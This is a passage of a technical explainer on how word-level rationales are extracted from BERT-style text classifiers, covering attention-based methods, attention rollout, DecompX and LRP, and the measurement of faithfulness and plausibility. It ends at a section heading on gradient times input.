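# Extracting word-level rationales from pretrained encoders to explain text classifiers

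## How an encoder classifies text, and what a rationale is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Many classifiers contain a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or piece of a word. A small output layer then turns those vectors into a label. A rationale is the subset of the input words given as the reason for the label. For example, a sentiment classifier would probably label the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" as positive, and the obvious rationale is "superb". It is harder to establish whether the classifier used that word, because the encoder mixes information from different words into each vector before the output layer produces a label. This matters in practice because, as Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning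 to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, nobody can tell whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender without accurate explanations.

The best-known encoder is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018); RoBERTa is a close variant. *mmBERT* (2025) describes encoders as still the predominant models for classification when speed matters, although they typically have fewer than a billion parameters, while text-generating models have reached a trillion. *NeoMME* (2026) cites Ettin, a comparison of encoders and text generators matched in shape, data order and training recipe. The encoders did better on classification and the generators on generation.

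### From the review to a label

The tokenizer first splits the review into tokens. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, so most common words have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. Suppose it splits "superb" into "super" and "b". The comma is also a token. BERT adds a special token, [CLS], before the text and a separator after it, so this review has 13 tokens.

Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "thin" doesn't reflect whether the surrounding words are about plots or acting. Twelve layers then process the vectors in turn, each replacing every vector with a new one. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

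The step that mixes the words is self-attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues made the basis of a whole architecture in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). From each hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions:

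$$z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. If the weights for "acting" were 0.5 on "super", 0.2 on "b", 0.2 on "acting" and 0.1 spread over everything else (invented figures), then the two pieces of "superb" would together have a weight of 0.7 in the result for "acting". BERT runs twelve such computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer and combines their outputs.

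The layer then adds the token's previous vector back in, which is called a residual connection, and rescales the sum. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, followed by another residual connection and rescaling. Attention runs in both directions, so "thin" can use information from "but" and "superb" to its right, whereas a token in a GPT-style text generator cannot use the tokens to its right.

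After the twelfth layer, the output layer uses only one of the thirteen hidden states, the [CLS] vector $C$. The output layer is a matrix $W$ with one row of 768 numbers per label, and the label probabilities are $\operatorname{softmax}(CW^{\top})$. If the row for "positive" gives a score of 1.1 and the row for "negative" gives −1.1, the probability of "positive" is 0.90.

The parameters come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by predicting hidden tokens (15 per cent of each text) from their context, and also by judging whether one sentence followed another. In fine-tuning, developers add the output layer and continue training on labelled examples, updating every parameter. For two labels, $W$ has 1,536 parameters and the encoder has 110 million, so nearly all the computation that distinguishes "superb" from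 "dreadful" has to happen inside the encoder. Devlin and colleagues caution that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

Newer classifiers use the same arrangement. For example, the sentiment classifier in *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) applies one linear layer and a softmax to the final [CLS] vector from the 395-million-parameter version of ModernBERT, a recent encoder.

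### Why the label does not point back to particular words

The [CLS] token has no meaning of its own in the review, so any information in its final vector about the plot or the acting came through attention. None of the vector's 768 numbers corresponds specifically to "superb". By the later layers, the hidden state at the position of "superb" also contains information from other words, so scoring the hidden states by their importance to the [CLS] vector doesn't isolate each word's contribution. Jain and colleagues make this the central difficulty, arguing that such scores reflect unknown interactions among all the input tokens and that displaying them as a heat-map over the original words is misleading.

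In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens. They ran 408 examples from a paraphrase corpus through the pretrained model and worked out what share of each hidden state came from each input token, using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in an input vector changes a later one. The median share from the token's own input was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. By this measure, about nine tenths of a typical final hidden state comes from other tokens.

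That sounds worse than it is. The examples averaged 58 tokens, so equal shares would have come to less than 2 per cent each, and in the last two layers the token in a given position was still the largest single contributor about 70 per cent of the time. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map from final hidden states back to input vectors, and a nearest-neighbour search then picked out the right token in 93 per cent of cases. So the vector in the place of "superb" is mostly made of other things and yet remains recognisably the vector of "superb". (They measured pretrained BERT, not a fine-tuned classifier, and fine-tuning might shift the figures.)

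*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) measures how much of a single attention block's output comes from context and how much from the token's own vector. The context's share is considerably below one half, largely because the residual connection carries the old vector forward. This is consistent with the heavy mixing described above, because mixing accumulates over layers. If each of twelve layers kept 80 per cent of a token's own material (an invented figure, and a crude model), only about 7 per cent would be left at the end. The single-block figure also leaves out the feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) criticizes that omission because the feed-forward network contains most of an encoder layer's parameters and can change what the attention step has mixed.

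Rationales are still possible, but a method has to work back from the vectors to the words, and the result is an estimate that needs checking.

### From importance scores to a rationale

Most methods first give each token an importance score, which measures how strongly it influenced the predicted label. A separate step then uses the scores to decide whether each word belongs in the rationale. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) writes the scores as a vector of real numbers $s$ and the decisions as a vector $r$ of zeros and ones. Papers often explain at length how they compute $s$ but spend only a sentence on how they convert it to $r$, although the conversion can change the result a good deal.

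Scores belong to tokens, and readers want words, so the pieces have to go back together. Jain and colleagues add up the scores of a word's pieces. Taking the mean or the maximum is also possible. Say "super" scores 0.26 and "b" scores 0.12. The sum gives "superb" 0.38, the maximum 0.26 and the mean 0.19. With the sum, the invented scores for the whole review, leaving out the comma, might be:

| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
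|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Summing the scores of each word's pieces puts "superb" first by a comfortable margin. Averaging them would have put "thin" first, even though the label being explained is positive. But summing is also biased, towards words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

The most common way to turn scores into a rationale is to take the top-scoring $k$ per cent of words. With nine words and $k$ at 33, that selects "thin", "acting" and "superb". A second way is to take the contiguous span of a given length with the highest total score. For three words, that is "acting is superb", with a total of 0.56. This span reads better, but it omits "thin" and includes "is", which scored almost nothing. A third way is to keep every word above a fixed score, so the rationale's length varies from text to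 text.

The researcher also has to choose $k$. Jain and colleagues fix it for each dataset, at 20 per cent for single sentences from film reviews and 30 per cent for full reviews. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales, sets it to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset.

The choice between top-$k$ and contiguous rationales can have a large effect. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) reports an experiment on the IMDB film reviews in which classifiers learned from the rationale words alone, so a poor rationale produced a poor classifier. With scores from integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, the classifier reached an F1 (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) of 59.7 on top-$k$ rationales and 82.5 on contiguous ones. With scores that multiply attention weights by their gradients,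 it reached 87.9 on top-$k$ rationales and 83.2 on contiguous ones. The gap between the two scoring methods was therefore 28 points on top-$k$ rationales but less than one point on contiguous ones.

Many scores measure how much a word matters but not in which direction, so a word that pulled the classifier towards "negative", like "thin" in the top three, can enter the rationale for "positive".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

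A rationale can be judged on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, and on its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*).

A rationale can be plausible but unfaithful, or the reverse. Suppose nearly everyone who mentioned the acting in the training data liked the film. A classifier fine-tuned on that data might rely on "acting" and hardly at all on "superb", so it would label "the acting is average" as positive. The rationale "superb" would then be plausible but unfaithful. The rationale "acting" would be faithful, but most people would find it strange, since the word could also appear in a negative review, as in "the acting is dreadful".

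Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the system will make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation warns them not to trust the label, but the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached that label. Helping users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They would also keep correct labels out of the test, since an explanation should work for the classifier's mistakes too.

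How much harm a false explanation does depends on who reads it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but false explanation may then be worse than a clumsy one. In the survey *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) still list the tension between the two properties as an open problem, and think language models make it worse.

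A rationale probably cannot be perfectly faithful, because it summarizes millions of multiplications in a few words. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone will always find an input on which a given method fails. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across tasks and regions of the input.

### Putting numbers on both

The standard measures of faithfulness work by deletion. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label on the full text $x$, $r$ for the rationale, and $x\setminus r$ for the text without it. DeYoung and colleagues define:

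$$\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)$$

Sufficiency is how much the predicted probability falls when we keep only the rationale, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much it falls when we remove the rationale, so higher is better. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.84 on "superb" alone, and 0.35 on the review without "superb". Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, both very good scores for a one-word rationale. The classifier that relies on "acting" might also give 0.90 on the full review, but 0.52 on "superb" alone and 0.88 without it. The same rationale would then have a sufficiency of 0.38 and a comprehensiveness of 0.02.

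Either number can be negative. Deleting "thin" from the review would probably raise the probability of "positive". If it rose to 0.96, the comprehensiveness of "thin" would be −0.06. To depend less on a single $k$, DeYoung and colleagues also average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. Both formulas assume that the classifier's output is informative when words have been removed from the text, which is open to dispute.

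For plausibility the usual measure compares the extracted words with a human rationale, the words that a person marked as the reason for the label. If $R$ is the extracted set and $H$ the human one, then

$$P=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|R|},\qquad Q=\frac{|R\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{token F1}=\frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is precision, the share of extracted words that the person also marked, and $Q$ is recall, the share of the person's words that the method found. Suppose an annotator marked "acting is superb". The scores in the table above then earn three different grades, depending only on the cut:

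| Selection | Rationale | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | superb | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Top three words | thin, acting, superb | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best span of three | acting is superb | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This calculation doesn't use the classifier's probabilities. "Superb" scores 0.50 whether the classifier relied on it or on "acting", so a high F1 cannot replace a deletion test. Annotators also disagree with one another, and many stop once they have marked enough words to justify the label, so a method can lose precision for finding a good word that the annotator skipped. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected new annotations for several datasets, marking all the supporting evidence.

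### The datasets

A few collections of texts recur throughout the research on rationales:

- **ERASER** brings together seven English datasets with human rationales, covering film reviews, clinical-trial articles, fact-checking, question answering and inference between sentences, with average lengths from 16 to 4,761 tokens.
- **BeerAdvocate** consists of beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, aroma and palate, plus a small test set in which people marked the passages about each aspect.
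- **HotelReviews** does much the same for hotels, with location, service and cleanliness as the aspects.
- **HateXplain** contains social-media posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, marking the words that led them to the first two labels.
- **SST-2**, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of short texts from film reviews, positive or negative; its standard release has no human rationales, so researchers use it mostly for deletion tests.

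## Reading importance from attention weights and tracing tokens through the layers

Attention weights are the most obvious source of importance scores because the encoder already computes them. The simplest method averages the heads in the last layer and scores each token by the weight [CLS] gives it. In a hypothetical example, if [CLS] gives 0.30 to the two pieces of "superb" combined and 0.05 to "thin", "superb" counts as six times as important.

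This method leaves out most of what the encoder does. It doesn't use the earlier layers, which have already moved information between positions. The weight of 0.30 belongs to the hidden states at the positions of "superb", which by then also contain a good deal of information from "acting" and "but". The method also omits the value vectors that the weights multiply, and a large weight on a very short vector adds little to [CLS]. It leaves out the residual connection, the feed-forward network and the output layer as well. Without the output layer, the scores would be the same whichever label we wanted to explain.

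In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which ought to depend on the subject. Above the third layer, the attention from [CLS] was almost uniform. They then compared this attention with blank-out scores, which measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes when one token is replaced with a placeholder for an unknown word. The average rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

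### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about attention weights in a simpler classifier, the bidirectional LSTM. This recurrent network reads the text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer then computes a weighted sum of the hidden states, and the output layer turns that sum into a label. This should be a favourable case for reading importance from attention weights, since there is only one set of them and the output layer receives only the weighted sum.

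Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on classification, question answering and natural language inference.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), attention had an average rank correlation of about 0.39 with gradients and 0.34 with leave-one-out scores. The correlations were 0.37 and about 0.30 on IMDB film reviews, and both were below 0.15 on newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder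 that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the two-label datasets. This suggests that a large part of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from different words into each hidden state, whereas in the simpler encoder a weight on a hidden state is a weight on a single word.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. In one negative film review, the original attention concentrated on "waste". They found another set of weights that favoured "was", and the output was 0.01 with both sets. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. They concluded that a heat-map of the original weights is misleading, since "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output.

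Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the weights that Jain and Wallace inserted by hand. Such weights are also unsurprising, since a two-label classifier reduces an average IMDB review of 179 tokens to a single number, and a great many weightings will give the same result. In their view, attention offers an explanation even if others exist.

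In their own experiments, forcing the attention to be uniform lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. Shuffling the weights proves little if a classifier hardly needs its attention layer, so they dropped the two news datasets. They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting values. On SST, the attention came out much the same each time. On the discharge summaries without diabetes, it varied a lot even when nobody altered it, which makes the deliberately altered weights look less remarkable there.

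Another experiment used the attention weights to guide a model that processes each word without access to its neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared the LSTM's weights with uniform weights, with weights that the simple model learned for itself, and with weights from an adversary, a complete model that they trained to attend differently from the original. These are the F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
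|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights beat the uniform ones on every dataset, while the adversary's did badly on SST and IMDB, so the learned weights are not arbitrary. But a word can be informative for a second model even if the LSTM did not rely on it, so the experiment is better evidence that attention finds useful words than that attention is faithful.

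Both sides accept Jain and Wallace's finding that, in these recurrent classifiers, attention ranks words only roughly as direct measures of influence do. Their stronger argument, that the existence of alternative weights discredits the learned ones, doesn't hold in its original form. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words should start from attention when other methods exist for that purpose. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate was still unlikely to end soon. Attention can also be the input to another method, as in ExpNet, which learns to score words from attention patterns.

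### Attention rollout

BERT has twelve attention layers where the LSTM classifier has one, so even perfectly meaningful weights would have to be combined across layers. Abnar and Zuidema's method for this is attention rollout. Write $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ for the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, in which row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to every token. Rollout averages this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

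$$M^{(\ell)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(\ell)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=M^{(L)}M^{(L-1)}\cdots M^{(1)}$$

The [CLS] row of $R$ contains the importance scores. Suppose a text has only two tokens, [CLS] and "superb", and the encoder has two layers with identical attention. [CLS] divides its attention equally, and "superb" gives 0.2 to [CLS] and 0.8 to itself. Then

$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad R=MM=\begin{pmatrix}0.5875&0.4125\\0.165&0.835\end{pmatrix}$$

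Rollout gives "superb" an importance of 0.4125, compared with 0.5 from raw attention. It multiplies the weights along each route from "superb" to the final [CLS] vector, then adds the products. Information from "superb" can take two routes. It can move to [CLS] in the first layer and stay there (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875), or stay in its own position in the first layer and move to [CLS] in the second (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225).

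Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow between a final vector and an input token. The narrowest pipe limits each route, so here both routes carry 0.25 and "superb" scores 0.5. In larger networks, routes share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text four times as long takes 256 times as much.

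On the verb task, rollout and flow matched blank-out scores much better than raw attention did. In the last layer, their correlations with those scores were 0.71 and 0.70, against 0.29 for raw attention. The results were much less encouraging for an ordinary text classifier, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) fine-tuned on SST-2. On 100 texts, the correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With agreement that low, rollout and gradients would often select different rationales for the same review.

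Abnar and Zuidema motivate rollout partly by saying that hidden states in higher layers no longer identify their input tokens. They cite Brunner and colleagues for this, but the claim goes further than that paper's measurements. As described in the previous section, those showed heavy mixing, but most final hidden states could still be matched to their input tokens. The mixing is the problem for raw attention, because a weight on the position of "superb" is partly a weight on other words, even if we can still tell which word was originally there.

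Rollout depends on some strong assumptions. It gives the residual connection half of the weight in every layer, but Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of BERT put the share that comes from context considerably below half. If the residual connection had 0.8 of the weight in the example above, the importance of "superb" would fall from 0.41 to 0.19. Rollout also treats the vectors as though attention averaged them without transforming them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds on the method, states that rollout describes propagation through attention and not the exact evolution of the hidden states. Rollout also gives the same scores for every label, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes about image classifiers. It would highlight the same words in our review whether we asked why the classifier chose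 "positive" or which words supported "negative".

### From weights to vectors

The next improvement was to take account of what the attention weights multiply. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, trace this line of work back to a 2020 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues, who replaced the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length, or norm, of the weighted value vector:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,v_j\rVert$$

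Suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.60 to the separator at the end of the review and 0.15 to "superb" (treated here as one token), but their value vectors have lengths of 0.2 and 3. The weighted vectors then have norms of 0.12 for the separator and 0.45 for "superb", so "superb" ranks higher by norm even though its attention weight is lower. In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues extended the analysis to the whole attention block, including its residual connection and rescaling.

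This describes a single layer. Two methods from 2022, GlobEnc and ALTI, compute such scores in every layer and then combine the layers with rollout. GlobEnc, which Modarressi also led, adds the second residual connection and the second rescaling, but not the feed-forward network between them. GlobEnc scores each contribution by its length.

Ferrando and colleagues, who developed ALTI, argued that the length of a contribution vector is unreliable here. They instead measured its distance from the block's output vector by summing the absolute differences, with a smaller distance meaning a larger contribution. Suppose that three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). The last two cancel, so the output is (3, 0). Those two would be the most important by length, at 5 each against 3, but the first token is the most important by distance, at 0 against 8 for each of the others.

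Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer, runs the rest of that layer, and measures how much the direction of every other token's new hidden state changes. If zeroing "superb" greatly changes the direction of the vector for "acting", then "acting" depended heavily on "superb" in that layer. The measurement includes the effect of the feed-forward network without approximating it. Value zeroing also relies on rollout to combine the single-layer scores into scores for the whole encoder.

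Modarressi and colleagues tested value zeroing on fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers and found that it performed poorly across the whole encoder. They admit a difference in set-up may have contributed, since the original work used language probes in the form of prompts. They mainly blame the original evaluation, which compared value zeroing's scores with those from blank-out. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may leave the prediction unchanged, so blank-out can give both a low score. This objection is fair and applies equally to Abnar and Zuidema's evaluation of rollout.

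### Carrying a vector for every word

Any method that uses rollout first reduces each contribution to a single number. Two contributions of the same size can point in different directions, and later layers may amplify one and ignore the other. DecompX avoids this by keeping the vectors. At every layer it writes the hidden state of token $i$ as a sum of pieces, one for each of the $N$ input tokens:

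$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

The piece $x_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of token $i$'s hidden state at layer $\ell$ that DecompX traces back to input token $k$. Initially, each token's hidden state consists entirely of its own piece. DecompX then passes the pieces separately through each component of the layer.

Self-attention is the easy part, because for given weights it only multiplies vectors by matrices and adds them:

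$$z_{i\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}=\sum_{h}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\,x_{j\Leftarrow k}^{\ell}W^{h}$$

Here $h$ indexes the heads, and $W^h$ combines a head's value and output matrices. Suppose that in the eighth layer [CLS] attends to "acting", whose hidden state contains a piece that came from "superb". That piece moves to [CLS] and is still credited to "superb", whereas rollout would pass along only a number.

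The residual connection adds the old pieces to the new ones. The rescaling step subtracts each piece's own mean and divides by the standard deviation of the complete vector, so the pieces still sum to the rescaled vector. Each component also adds a constant vector, its bias, which doesn't come from any word. DecompX shares the bias among the pieces in proportion to the size of their dot products with it.

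The feed-forward network is harder, because its activation function $f$ is not linear and $f(a+b)$ doesn't generally equal $f(a)+f(b)$. For each neuron, DecompX replaces $f$ with a straight line through the origin and the point where the neuron actually is. If $\zeta$ is the neuron's total input and $\zeta_k$ the part from token $k$, then

$$\theta=\frac{f(\zeta)}{\zeta},\qquad f(\zeta)=\sum_{k}\theta\,\zeta_{k}$$

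The total is exact, but the division among words is a convention. Suppose a neuron receives +2 from "superb" and −3 from "thin", for a total of −1. BERT's activation function turns −1 into about −0.16, so $\theta$ is 0.16, and DecompX assigns +0.32 to "superb" and −0.48 to "thin". But without "thin" the neuron would have received 2 and produced 1.95. So "thin" lowered the output by about 2.1, over four times the 0.48 that DecompX assigns to it. Modarressi and colleagues say that they chose the approximation for completeness and efficiency, and that more complex alternatives might capture more.

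DecompX also treats the attention weights $\alpha$ as fixed, so if "but" made [CLS] attend more strongly to "superb", DecompX doesn't attribute that effect to "but".

Finally, the pieces of the [CLS] vector go through the output layer in the same way. The score $y_c$ for label $c$ is then the sum of the words' contributions, $y_c=\sum_k y_{c\Leftarrow k}$. For our review, the score of 1.1 for "positive" might consist of +1.0 from "superb", +0.4 from "acting", −0.5 from "thin" and +0.2 from everything else (invented figures). Unlike the scores in the previous section, these contributions show whether a word counts for or against a label, so "thin" would no longer enter the rationale for "positive".

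### How well DecompX does

Modarressi and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers for four datasets. Besides SST-2 and HateXplain, these were MNLI, which is about inference between two sentences, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. They masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell, averaged over different amounts of masking. This is close to comprehensiveness, except that BERT's mask token takes the place of each removed token. Higher is better:

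| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the output layer | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

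DecompX performs best on all four datasets, by a wide margin on SST-2. In another test on SST-2, keeping only the 10 per cent of tokens that DecompX ranked highest lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.64 per cent, from 92.89 per cent on full sentences. The drop was 7.34 per cent with the best of the other vector methods and 15.6 per cent with the best gradient method. Treating these results as evidence of faithfulness assumes that deletion tests measure it properly, which is a separate question.

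Without the output layer (last row of the table), DecompX scores 0.288 on SST-2, less than either GlobEnc or ALTI. So its advantage there depends heavily on identifying which label each word supports. That makes sense, because a method without signs will mask some words like "thin" early on, which raises the probability of "positive". Keeping the vectors separate also seems to help, but by less. Without the output layer, DecompX still beats GlobEnc with feed-forward networks by about 0.06 on MNLI and 0.03 on QNLI and HateXplain. The contribution of the feed-forward networks also varies, from 0.133 on SST-2 to almost nothing on QNLI.

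Leaving out the biases hardly affects the ranking and slightly improves the SST-2 score, from 0.627 to 0.635. Modarressi and colleagues keep them because otherwise the contributions don't add up to the label's score and the point separating positive from negative contributions shifts.

DecompX needs a lot of memory for long texts. For a 512-token review, it stores 512 pieces for each of 512 positions, or about 200 million numbers per layer in the smaller BERT, where the encoder itself needs about 393,000. Its advantage may also be specific to text. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) compared attribution methods, including a version of DecompX without biases, on image classifiers. On one standard model, averaged over four datasets, DecompX scored 37.4 in a deletion test, against 35.1 for rollout, 43.1 for raw attention and 26.9 for a random ordering. They were promoting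 their own method, but Pilehvar also helped develop DecompX, so there is no obvious reason to suspect an unfair test.

### Starting from the label

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does the same kind of accounting in the opposite direction. It starts with the score of a label and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it contributed. If $z_i$ is the value of input neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ its connection to output neuron $j$, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ has received, then

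$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose an output neuron has a relevance of 1.1 and a value of 2, the sum of +3 from one input and −1 from another. The inputs receive relevances of 1.65 and −0.55, which add up to 1.1. Apart from biases, the word scores therefore sum to the label's score.

The formula doesn't cover the nonlinear parts of a transformer. LRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged and treats the standard deviation in the rescaling step as a constant. The usual version for transformers also treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors. AttnLRP, from 2024, gives half of it to the attention weights and passes that half on to the queries and keys that produced them. In our review, "but" could then receive relevance for directing attention towards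 "superb".

Like DecompX, the usual version of LRP treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as fixed and replaces each activation function with a straight line through the origin. The remaining calculation is linear, so following it forwards or backwards gives the same result. Leaving biases aside, the two methods should therefore give nearly the same word scores. LRP needs much less compute, since it takes only one forward and one backward pass, while DecompX also provides the pieces at every layer and the scores for every label.

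*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP and AttnLRP with ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI for text generators that also splits up the output score. The paper does not test DecompX, but its LRP results are probably a fair guide to how DecompX would perform.

Instead of deleting words, they used a task where the right answer is known. The model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the explanation should point to the verb's subject. They collected 29,000 examples from real text, found the subjects with an automatic parser, and kept only the cases where the model chose correctly. This table gives the share of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

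| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

There are no results for ALTI-Logit on BERT because BERT rescales its vectors at a different point in the layer, and the method would have needed a substantial redesign.

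AttnLRP is best or joint best on BERT and Llama, but ALTI-Logit is best on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why, given how similar the architectures are. This difference is a good reason to ignore rankings from text generators when explaining a BERT classifier. Even a ranking from BERT may not carry over, because choosing a verb form is a different task from judging a review. A correct verb form also doesn't prove that the model relied on the subject.

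Details of the test can affect scores as much as the method does. An earlier benchmark of this kind treated the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. On another measure, the average of one divided by the subject's rank, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small in that benchmark and 0.81 with the correct subjects.

The gap between LRP (0.688) and gradient × input (0.292) on BERT-base comes entirely from how they treat the nonlinear parts. Arras and colleagues prove that LRP is equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient after freezing certain quantities, such as the attention weights, so that no gradient passes through them. Their implementation of AttnLRP based on this equivalence ran almost twice as fast on BERT-base as the existing one. Using the size of the plain gradient, with nothing frozen, identified the subject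 in BERT-base as often as AttnLRP did. This method needs no special rules, but the size has no sign, so it could not have separated "thin" from "superb".

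## Gradients and learned masks

The methods in the previous section follow information through the parts of the encoder. Another approach is to change the trained classifier's input and measure how the output responds. Gradients describe the response to infinitesimal changes, while other methods replace whole words. Some methods also search for the best set of words to replace, and a few train a second network to predict that set.

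### Gradient times input

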